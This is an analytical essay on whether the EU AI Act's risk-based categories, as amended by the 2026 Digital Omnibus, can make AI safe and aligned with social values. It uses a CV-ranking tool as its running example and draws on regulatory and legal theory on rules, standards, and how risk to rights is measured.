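# Can risk-based legal categories secure AI safety and alignment with society's values?

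## What is a risk-based legal category, and what is it meant to secure?

A risk-based legal category is a class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems or models that lawmakers define by its presumed risk and use to determine which legal duties apply. The most developed example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the EU AI Act. It bans a short list of AI uses and allows a longer list only if the system meets detailed requirements. For some systems, people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry hardly any duties. The EU passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

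Supporters of such laws expect them to make AI safe and keep it in line with the rights and values of the society that uses it. How far sorting by risk can achieve that depends partly on how the sorting works, which is easiest to follow with a single product.

### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Suppose a software company trains a tool on past hiring records to rank job applicants. The tool compares each CV with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the five most promising candidates. Under the Act, the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Both have duties. As amended, Article 2 extends those duties to companies outside the EU that sell there or whose systems produce output for use there. The amended text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),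 a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or those whose sole purpose is scientific research.

The tool must also be an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, so long as they can affect the physical or virtual world. The system may adapt after its release but need not, so a tool that stays the same after it is sold still qualifies.

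Whether software meets this definition depends mainly on whether it "infers". A spreadsheet that gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience applies a rule that a person wrote, and recital 12 of the Act excludes software of that kind. The ranking tool meets the definition because it learned from old records what a strong application looks like, though the spreadsheet might treat applicants just as unfairly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making falls outside the Act for this reason. Guidelines from the Commission, the EU's executive, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Act's scope therefore depends first on how the software works, and risk is considered only for software within that scope.

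Article 5 contains the bans, of which there are ten in the amended text. They include bans on manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine because it combines the two bans that legislators added in 2026, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A plain CV ranker does none of these things, but one that inferred candidates' emotions from video of their faces could come under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, and one that guessed their religion or sexual orientation from biometric data would come under another ban. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to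 €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A legal use may still make the tool a high-risk system, and Article 6 sets out two ways this can happen. The first concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is a typical case. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI function that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

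The ranking tool is not part of such a product, so it falls under the other route, Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Commission may add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

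The draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page include a tool almost identical to this one. It produces scores and a "top 5", and recruiters remain free to override it. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. (Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk; one of the Commission's examples is a program that only schedules interviews.) On the same page, the Commission excludes tools that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves from the high-risk category, even though the matching technique could be much the same. The legal class depends on the use and, in this case, also on who controls the tool.

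High-risk status brings the heaviest duties short of a ban. The provider will have to manage risks over the tool's whole life, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the tool, the provider must also check that it meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider of a hiring tool does this check itself. According to a recital of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are at present the only Annex III systems whose assessment can require an outside body.

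Suppose the company also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about pay and holidays and has no part in selection. The chatbot is not high-risk, but Article 50 of the Act requires its provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The article also has rules on marking synthetic images, audio and text and on disclosing deep fakes. If the ranking tool interviewed candidates by chat, its provider would have to meet both the disclosure requirement and the full high-risk requirements. The Commission usually presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none), which does not show this overlap.

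A desk-booking tool for a shared office, another of the Commission's examples, is at the base of the pyramid. It assigns desks without evaluating anyone. The Act places only one duty on its provider and deployer, a general one in Article 4 to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty was stricter in the 2024 text, which required them to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of understanding. Since the amendment, they need only take measures to support it, without having to guarantee any particular level. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so classification changes little for most of the market.

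### The separate track for general-purpose models

The categories described so far sort systems by their use. Large language models can draft a contract, write code or score a CV, so they have no single use, and the Act has separate rules for them. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Such a model is a component of an AI system, which is the finished product with an interface and a purpose.

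Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some exceptions apply to open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once the computing power used to train it passes a threshold. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

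Both tracks can apply to one product. If the company builds its ranking tool on another firm's language model, the model's maker has duties under the general-purpose track, and the tool's provider has the high-risk duties. In principle, the two firms must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs to comply. If the same model were used in a desk-booking tool, nobody would have high-risk duties.

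### How the categories came about, and when they apply

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission, published the EU's first major text on the subject, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out seven non-binding requirements for AI of every kind, with no risk categories: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

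The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020 introduced sorting by risk, with two levels. An application would be high-risk if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its use there involved significant risk. Only high-risk applications would face mandatory requirements, and providers of all others could opt for a voluntary quality label. The Commission also considered a few uses high-risk in any sector, including recruitment, so hiring tools have been treated as high-risk from the start.

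In April 2021 the Commission proposed the Act, which would ban some AI practices, regulate high-risk systems, impose transparency duties on certain systems and leave the rest unregulated. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and the negotiators added rules for these models before they reached agreement in December 2023. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

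Much of the 2019 list survives in the Act. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency became binding requirements for high-risk systems, whereas the 2019 guidelines were non-binding and addressed all AI. Environmental sustainability appears mainly in Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Whether it was worth giving up broader coverage for legal force depends largely on which systems count as high-risk.

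The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products, but an amending regulation postponed both dates. According to its recitals 2 and 40, the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Published accounts give different dates for the amendment's adoption. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June, and the regulation bears the date of its signature, 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The dates now in force, which also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are as follows.

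| Category | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 5) | Social scoring | No sale or use in the EU | 2 February 2025; for the two bans added in 2026, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system, Annex III | Tool that ranks job applicants | Mandatory requirements and conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system, product route | Software that guides a surgical robot | Mandatory requirements and conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
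| System with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbot; image generator | Disclosure or marking | 2 August 2026; for the marking duty of generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Any other AI system | Desk-booking tool | Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI model | Large language model | Documentation; further duties where there is systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

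Under Article 111, the duties that begin in December 2027 do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then, unless its design later changes significantly. A single unit is enough to qualify, so if the company sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the requirements. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

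Because of the delay, no provider of a hiring tool has had to meet any high-risk requirement as of December 2026, so nobody can yet observe how those requirements affect hiring. Arguments about whether this part of the Act succeeds or fails have to rest on the legal text, experiments, trial runs and experience with similar laws.

Outside Europe, binding law of this type is less common. Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators had kept to ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts. South Korea is the clearest exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as hiring and loan screening. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.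 In December 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law with its own risk levels. Canada's government proposed rules for "high-impact systems" in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### Safety, rights and alignment are different goals

The hiring tool shows why it helps to distinguish safe AI, ethical AI and aligned AI, which public discussion of these laws often treats as one thing.

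Safety concerns harm to people's life, health or property and, more loosely, the system's reliability. A tool that ranks CVs injures nobody, and it may be reliable, giving the same CV the same score every time and resisting tampering. Yet if it learned from twenty years of records in which managers preferred men, it may consistently rank women lower. That would fail the second goal, which is respect for fundamental rights and the ethical principles behind them, such as fairness and human dignity. Fundamental rights here are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

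Value alignment means that an AI system's own behaviour accords with human values, and not merely with the instructions of its developer or user. For example, an employer might instruct a hiring tool to favour people who are likely to stay in a badly paid job because they have few alternatives. Even if the tool followed this instruction accurately and put no protected group at a disadvantage, many people would still object to the values behind this way of choosing applicants. Alignment raises the problem of whose values should count when employers, applicants and the wider public disagree, which a test of mechanical safety, for example, largely avoids.

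The legislators wrote the first two goals into the Act but did not name the third. Article 1 begins with the functioning of the EU's internal market and the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. It then calls for "a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as for democracy, the environment and the rule of law, and ends with support for innovation. The market comes first for constitutional as well as political reasons, since the EU passed the Act under its power to harmonise national rules for that market.

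The phrase in Article 1 of the EU AI Act that comes closest to alignment is "human-centric and trustworthy", but Article 3, which defines some seventy terms, defines neither adjective. Democracy and the rule of law are values of a society, but Article 1 aims to protect them from harmful effects of AI. A system could leave elections undisturbed without acting on any democratic value. The Act's stated purpose therefore includes protecting certain social values, but it would be a stretch to read it as a promise that AI systems will act on them.

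### Two claims to test

The Commission's draft guidelines put the case for the high-risk category in two sentences, and each contains a claim that could be false.

One claim is about selection. According to the draft, the category covers "only those AI systems that pose a significant risk" to people's health or safety, or that threaten their fundamental rights. If that is wrong, the category is over-inclusive and burdens systems that did not need the duties. But a law meant to deliver a high level of protection must also avoid being under-inclusive, or missing systems that do pose such a risk. The spreadsheet with its fixed points for degrees and experience is a small example of what the category can miss, and the draft's sentence would remain true however many such cases there were. The fuller claim to test is therefore that the category includes few systems it shouldn't and misses few that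 it should include.

The other claim is that the requirements work. According to the draft, they exist to ensure that high-risk systems are "trustworthy, safe to use, and respect fundamental rights". This assumes that complying with the law gives a system these qualities, or at least makes them much more likely. But the law could classify the ranking tool correctly, and its provider could examine the data, write the documentation and arrange for human oversight, and the tool might still place women lower. Conversely, even effective requirements do not help people affected by a system that is not on the list. Because either claim can be false when the other is true, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

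Neither sentence in the draft covers value alignment. The claim that risk-based categories also secure alignment requires the further premise that a system whose provider has met these duties will, as a result, act in line with the values of the people around it.

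## Why sort AI systems by risk at all?

The EU could have placed the same requirements on every AI system. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI applications. The Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk applications only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Industry and public authorities agreed with that limit, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to oppose it. Anyone who defends risk categories needs to justify exempting most systems from the mandatory requirements.

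### The case for categories

The Commission expected few people to supervise the Act. It estimated that each member state might need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for this, and that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. On those figures, a law with the same duties for all applications would give each official roughly 7 to 20 times as many systems to watch, and most of the additional ones would resemble the desk-booking tool.

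Regulators in other fields have always had to choose what to enforce because, as Black and Baldwin (2010) observe in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, they cannot enforce every rule in every firm all the time. A risk-based system requires them to choose openly and by a stated method, when they might otherwise react to the latest complaint or newspaper story. This is a reason to give minor risks less attention, but not to ignore them. Low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what a regulator oversees, as Black and Baldwin (2012) point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low*.

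Firms also need to know their duties before they spend money on a product. A company planning a tool that ranks applicants can see from the European Commission's worked examples that the tool will probably be high-risk. The company can then budget for data checks and documentation from the start, or build something else.

Another reason to sort by risk is proportionality, which is a legal obligation in the EU as well as a sensible aim. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids EU action that goes beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. The Commission expected compliance to cost up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, and verification a further 2 to 5 per cent. An employer's software supplier might reasonably bear that cost for a tool that affects who gets a job, but the same spending on a tool that assigns desks would prevent hardly any harm.

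Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that unless the law intervenes in the same way for all AI systems, their providers and their deployers, it needs some classification to determine where and how it intervenes. This is correct, but it does not follow that the classification must be based on risk. Lawmakers could instead classify systems by company size or by the technique the software uses, though risk relates more directly to the purpose of preventing harm. Nor does it follow that lawmakers must classify systems in advance, since a court that awards damages after an accident also sorts cases.

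### How risk-based regulators work

The method is older than AI regulation. British regulators of the environment, food, workplace safety and finance adopted versions of it before the government's Hampton Review recommended it for all regulators in 2005. Baldwin and Black (2016) describe the method's core proposal as focusing effort on the most serious risks to a regulator's objectives.

The systems varied widely, but Black and Baldwin found five elements common to all of them. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, restates these elements as tasks for the regulator:

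1. Define what is at risk, such as public health or the stability of banks.
2. Decide how much risk is tolerable. Black and Baldwin note that politics often settles this in practice, because ministers, the press and the public may tolerate less risk than the regulator does.
3. Assess the hazard and its likelihood. Regulators look at the dangers inherent in an activity and at how well the firm controls them, including its compliance record.
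4. Score or rank firms or activities. Some regulators use high, medium and low, while the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had fifteen categories.
5. Link inspectors and other resources to the scores.

The EU AI Act has a counterpart to each task, but it uses the results differently. The regulators Black and Baldwin describe typically score individual firms and inspect the riskier ones more often. Every firm must follow the same rules, so a restaurant with a low risk score gets fewer visits but must still keep its kitchen clean. EU lawmakers instead scored types of use, and the result determines which duties apply. If they leave a harmful type of hiring software off the high-risk list, its provider has no high-risk duties for anyone to inspect.

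Mistakes in legal categories are also harder to correct than mistakes in inspection scores. An inspector who finds rats can raise a restaurant's risk score the same day, and good management can lower it. Good management does not take a CV-ranking system out of Annex III, and adding a new use to the annex requires a formal legal act by the Commission. Scarce staff are therefore a strong reason to rank systems for inspection, but exempting most systems from the duties altogether rests more on proportionality.

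### Where the method has worked best

Meat inspection is a favourable case for sorting by risk. In the EU system that Fry describes, farmers and abattoirs share information about the risks in their animals, and any animal or carcass that shows signs of risk gets a further examination. Risk here means danger to public health, which inspectors measure by whether bacteria such as *Salmonella enterica* and *Escherichia coli* are present.

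Several things make this manageable. A laboratory can detect the bacteria, and nobody disputes that food poisoning is bad. Inspectors can draw on more than a century of experience, and abattoirs process so many animals that patterns emerge. Most usefully, if carcasses in the low-risk group keep testing positive for *Salmonella*, the authorities can see that the category is wrong and change it.

Regulators still need judgement even when harms can be counted. Fry notes that EU countries measure and evaluate food risks quite differently under the same rules, and according to Black and Baldwin, British food regulators relied mainly on qualitative assessments. But others can use countable harms to check an inspector's judgement.

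Finance is a less encouraging example. After the banking crisis of 2007 to 2009, Black and Baldwin wrote of a widespread perception that Britain's risk-based approach had "signally failed" to protect the public. They do not trace the failure to a single cause, but they warn that rare events provide little basis for calculating probabilities, and that a numerical score can hide the uncertainty behind it. The collapse of a banking system is one such rare event. They still favour risk-based regulation, provided that regulators combine it with other methods, assess how it performs and modify it.

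Some harms from AI systems are much easier to detect than others. When software in a medical device gives the wrong dose, the hospital can recognise and report the patient's injury, and regulators have long experience with such devices. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether a tool ranked them unfairly, and a pattern of unfair ranking appears only when someone compares many applicants. Scholars also dispute whether harm to rights can be graded at all.

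There is also little practical experience to draw on. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first yearly review of the banned practices and the uses in Annex III. The Commission consulted member states and the public and analysed databases of AI incidents. Member states said they had little concrete data to justify changing the bans, and that it was too early to amend Annex III because its duties did not yet apply. The Commission concluded that neither list needed amending yet (Smith, 2026, *The Commission reviewed its AI list*), but with so little evidence, this does not show that the lists are accurate.

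### Why no category fits its purpose exactly

Better data would improve the lists but not make them perfect. Legal theorists have long studied why, mostly with examples much simpler than AI.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained the basic problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant owner bans dogs to keep customers from being disturbed. The ban relies on the generalisation that dogs disturb people, which is often true. But it is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a shouting guest. Any rule that uses a general description in place of its purpose will have errors of both kinds.

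The entry for hiring tools in Annex III works like the sign. *Recital 57*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, justifies the entry on the grounds that such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. If repeated audits showed that a CV ranker was fairer than the recruiters it assists, it would still be classed as high-risk, even though it may be reducing the harm that concerned the legislators. The Act does not cover the fixed-points spreadsheet, which can harm just as many people's careers.

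Bertuzzi (2026) reported that March, in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, that the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Act's existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Legislators added a ban on them in July.

Schauer argued that if officials ignored a rule whenever it defeated its purpose, the rule would have no effect, because they would be applying the purpose directly in every case. People could no longer rely on the rule when planning, and whoever judged the purpose would have the power to decide. For a hiring tool, the provider would usually make that judgment first, and it has a commercial interest in finding the tool harmless.

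In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that the general words in rules have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less certain whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. In doubtful cases, Hart argued, an official has to make a choice that the word alone does not determine.

"Safety component" is such a term in the EU AI Act, which classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the gas supply. Software that detects dangerous pressure in a pipeline and closes a valve is a clear case. Software that closes the same valve when it finds an intruder in the pipeline's computer network is harder to classify. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines distinguish safety components from cybersecurity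 components by whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. That test settles many cases, but people may still disagree about how direct the protection is here, because the words used in a definition can be unclear themselves.

Lawmakers could use a broad phrase instead of lists. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers set the number before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, since someone has to do the research first, but standards take more work to follow and apply, since every driver and every court has to figure out what they require.

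Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often people use the law. If a rule costs *d* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once people have applied it more than *d*/*s* times. Suppose that defining high-risk hiring tools costs €10 million more than writing a general phrase, and that the definition saves each provider €20,000 in legal advice. The definition pays for itself once 500 providers have used it. For a type of system that only three companies sell, the general phrase would be cheaper. Frequent technical change also favours the general phrase, because lawmakers have to keep paying to update the definition.

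While preparing the Act, the Commission considered a law closer to a standard, with only general criteria that each provider would have used to judge the risk of its own system. The Commission accepted that this might catch high-risk uses its own list missed, but rejected the idea because companies would have faced more uncertainty and higher costs in finding out whether the law applied to them. The final Act mixes the two approaches. Annex III is mostly a list of rules, while the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk is much like a standard.

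Kaplow also argued that the errors come more from simplicity than from the use of rules, which critics of lists sometimes overlook. Lawmakers can reduce the errors by writing a detailed rule with many exceptions, but such a rule takes longer to write and is harder for a small company to understand.

A harmless system inside the high-risk category, or a harmful one outside it, is therefore not enough to refute the category, because any alternative would have such cases too. Useful criticism requires estimating how many there are and how serious each one is. The total loss from these cases is roughly the number of harmless systems included times the burden of the duties on each, plus the number of harmful systems left out times the harm the duties would have prevented in each.

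The total does not show who is harmed by each kind of error. Over-inclusion costs the provider of a harmless CV ranker money. The provider knows how much, and it can claim an exemption or complain to the Commission. Under-inclusion harms people such as the applicant whom the spreadsheet filters out, who may miss out on a job without learning why. Lawmakers will probably hear about over-inclusion sooner and more often, so the volume of complaints is a poor guide to which error is larger.

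### Did the lists come from evidence of risk?

Some critics accept all of this but object to how the EU set its risk categories. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating AI by risk is right, but that important parts of the Act do not do so. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an association of technology companies, supported the research. Several of the criticisms would lead to lighter duties for such companies, though others concern dangerous systems that the Act leaves out.

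The first criticism is that the AI Act counts risks without weighing benefits. Ebers gives the example of medical AI that is more accurate than simpler software but whose reasoning doctors cannot follow. Under the EU's medical devices regulation, a manufacturer can justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows the same trade-off.

Gasiola and colleagues, who are not replying to Ebers, read the Act differently. In their account, classifying a system means weighing its possible harm against its purpose, and then weighing the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. Their example is the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Systems covered by the exception may endanger employees' rights just as much, but their purpose is more important, so they are classed as high-risk instead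 of banned. The Act also requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III. Ebers knows of this requirement but wants a separate test that weighs benefits against risks, instead of treating benefits as one factor among many.

Gasiola and colleagues have the better argument on whether the Act leaves room for benefits. They show that its structure is consistent with weighing benefits against risks, but not that legislators weighed the benefits of each listed use. They also concede that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, in either its original assessment or its later guidelines.

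That concession supports the second criticism, which concerns evidence. The Act has criteria for changing Annex III, but Ebers argues that nobody explained how those criteria led to the original list. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers, and it admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added more bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

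This criticism goes somewhat too far for the Commission's first draft. Its staff began with 132 AI uses collected by international standards bodies and screened them against criteria such as how severe the harm could be, whether people could opt out and whether the outcome could be reversed. The draft therefore followed a method, though one that relied more on judgement than on measurements of how often harm occurs. The criticism applies more strongly to the uses that legislators added during the negotiations.

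The third criticism is that the categories are closed. Annex III settles the risk for typical uses in advance, without anyone assessing the particular system. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall within a listed area, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. Health care software that affects patients may fall outside the categories if it does not legally count as a medical device. Ebers would prefer case-by-case classification. In Kaplow's terms, this means moving from a rule towards a standard, and companies would lose some of the advance notice that is one of the main reasons for having categories. Ebers does not think the whole Act needs rewriting, since the Commission can already issue guidelines, amend the uses in Annex III and add exemptions.

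A list is also not arbitrary merely because politicians negotiated it. Gasiola and colleagues attribute the choice of when to regulate to legislative discretion, and an elected legislature has a good claim to make that choice. Research could show how often CV rankers place qualified women lower, but not how many unfair rejections are tolerable or how much employers should pay to avoid one. Black and Baldwin found that even specialist regulators make such choices, and they reject the idea that risk-based systems are neutral technical instruments.

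The reply defends the legislators' right to decide which harms matter, but it doesn't show that the systems they listed cause those harms more often or more severely than the systems they left out. The Commission states that the high-risk category covers only systems that pose a significant risk. This is partly a factual claim, which Parliament cannot make true by voting for it.

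## Can harm to rights and values be measured as risk?

Testing the Commission's claim about significant risk requires some way to tell how much risk a system poses. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition comes from technical fields, where the harm is usually an injury or a breakdown, but the Act also applies it to fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues show that each of the definition's main terms (probability, severity and combination) has several reasonable readings. A system's category can depend on which readings the assessor chooses.

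### Probability of which event?

A probability is the probability of some event, and Article 3(2) doesn't specify which event to count. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. The forecaster may mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

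The same ambiguity affects AI systems. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, and people hold ten million conversations with it in a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or about 0.000045. The chance of at least one harmful conversation is therefore about 99.995 per cent. The provider and a regulator could truthfully report very different risks for the same chatbot if the provider measured risk per conversation and the regulator measured it per year.

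The second figure has a drawback too. It approaches 100 per cent for any widely used product with a small error rate, so it hardly distinguishes a chatbot that harms ten people a year from one that harms ten thousand. The expected number of victims does distinguish them. Counting harms over a whole population also reveals those that look trivial one at a time. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly.

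This problem makes measurement harder but not impossible. An assessor can still state the event, the period and the number of people exposed, and Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

Rare harms are harder to measure. Suppose the chatbot's provider runs 300 test conversations and finds no dangerous advice. If probability means observed frequency, the risk is zero. A Bayesian statistician, who adjusts a prior estimate to the evidence, would arrive at a figure above zero. A cautious regulator might ask how high the true rate could be. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, 300 harmless conversations in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so the test cannot confidently exclude rates just below 1 per cent. Over ten million conversations, the possible estimates range from no victims to nearly 100,000, and a provider that can choose the method has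 an obvious interest in choosing the one that gives zero.

More testing would narrow that range for the chatbot. It would narrow the range much less for the use of AI to make a biological weapon, because nobody can repeat that event under test conditions. For such events, the probability in the formula is largely a judgement about how cautious to be.

### Severity without a common unit

An assessor also needs a unit of severity to compare one harm with another. Economists often use money because they can add it up. This works fairly well for property damage or lost business, but badly for harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. The Commission accepted in its impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

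Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. But the award compensates one person for one transfer, and a regulator cannot infer from it how the harm compares with that of an unfairly rejected job application, or how much an employer should spend to prevent either.

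Severity can also depend on who is judging it. An owner may value a family home far above its market price. Loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, since the harm can be a fear of future misuse or a decision not to speak freely. When a system influences millions of later decisions, assessors have to find those effects before they can judge how bad they are.

### Multiply, or look at severity first?

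Even if regulators solved the problem of units and could give every harm a number, they would still have to decide how to combine severity with probability. The most familiar method is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

Consider two systems, each with one possible harm. System A has a 30 per cent chance of causing a harm of severity 10. System B has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 10,000. Suppose that a system counts as high-risk if its expected harm exceeds 2.

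| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Severity | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | 3 | 1 |
| Class if expected harm must exceed 2 | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Class if severity must exceed 1,000 | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The last row applies what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach. The regulator assesses severity first and estimates probability only for systems that pass the severity threshold. System A drops out immediately. System B passes and is high-risk, unless the regulator then judges its probability low enough to ignore. The two methods therefore give opposite results from the same facts.

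Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implicitly considers the severity of harm before its probability. Apart from its exceptions, the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places applies without anyone estimating how likely a particular system is to cause harm. Annex III likewise lists uses whose effects could be severe, and a low probability of harm matters later, when a provider claims that its system poses no significant risk. Some bans do mention probability, such as the one on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a second test that follows a judgement about severity.

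Their reading explains the structure of the Act better than expected harm does, since a regulator who only multiplied probability by severity would often have to tolerate System B. But if each system exposed ten million people to its risk, System A would produce three times as much total expected harm as System B, and a severity-first rule would still exclude System A unless the regulator counted the number of people affected as part of severity. The rule puts preventing grave harm to individuals ahead of preventing mild harm to many. Lawmakers can defend that priority, but they need grounds other than the word "combination".

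### Are rights a matter of degree?

A deeper objection is that harm to rights does not belong in such a calculation. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, discuss this problem in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, also requires organisations to assess risks to people's rights. Yeung and Bygrave illustrate ordinary risk assessment with a technology that cleans a lake but is toxic to the 100 fish in it. If the technology is projected to kill 20 per cent of the fish, the operator can weigh the expected loss of 20 fish against the value of cleaner water.

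The calculation works because everyone knows what the unwanted event is and each fish counts the same. Yeung and Bygrave describe fundamental rights as "moral boundary markers", so that any unjustified interference with one is a serious moral wrong. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex, the employer has wronged her even if it treated the next 99 women fairly. They say that combining risk with rights may therefore look contradictory, but they aim to find a workable meaning for the combination.

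Suppose one tool makes 10,000 applicants fill in a pointless form, a harm with a severity of 1 for each, while another shuts ten applicants out of a profession, a harm with a severity of 1,000 for each. The total harm is 10,000 in both cases. If those ten people all have a speech impairment that the tool misreads, averaging the harm across all applicants hides both how badly the ten are affected and why. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, object that accepting a rights risk for a certain percentage of the population means denying those people equal moral worth.

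The objection is a strong argument against trading violations for benefits, but a weaker one against counting them. Even if discrimination has no degrees, an auditor can still estimate how many people a tool discriminates against, and an employer should want to know whether the number is two or two hundred. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that discriminating against two people is acceptable because the tool saves money.

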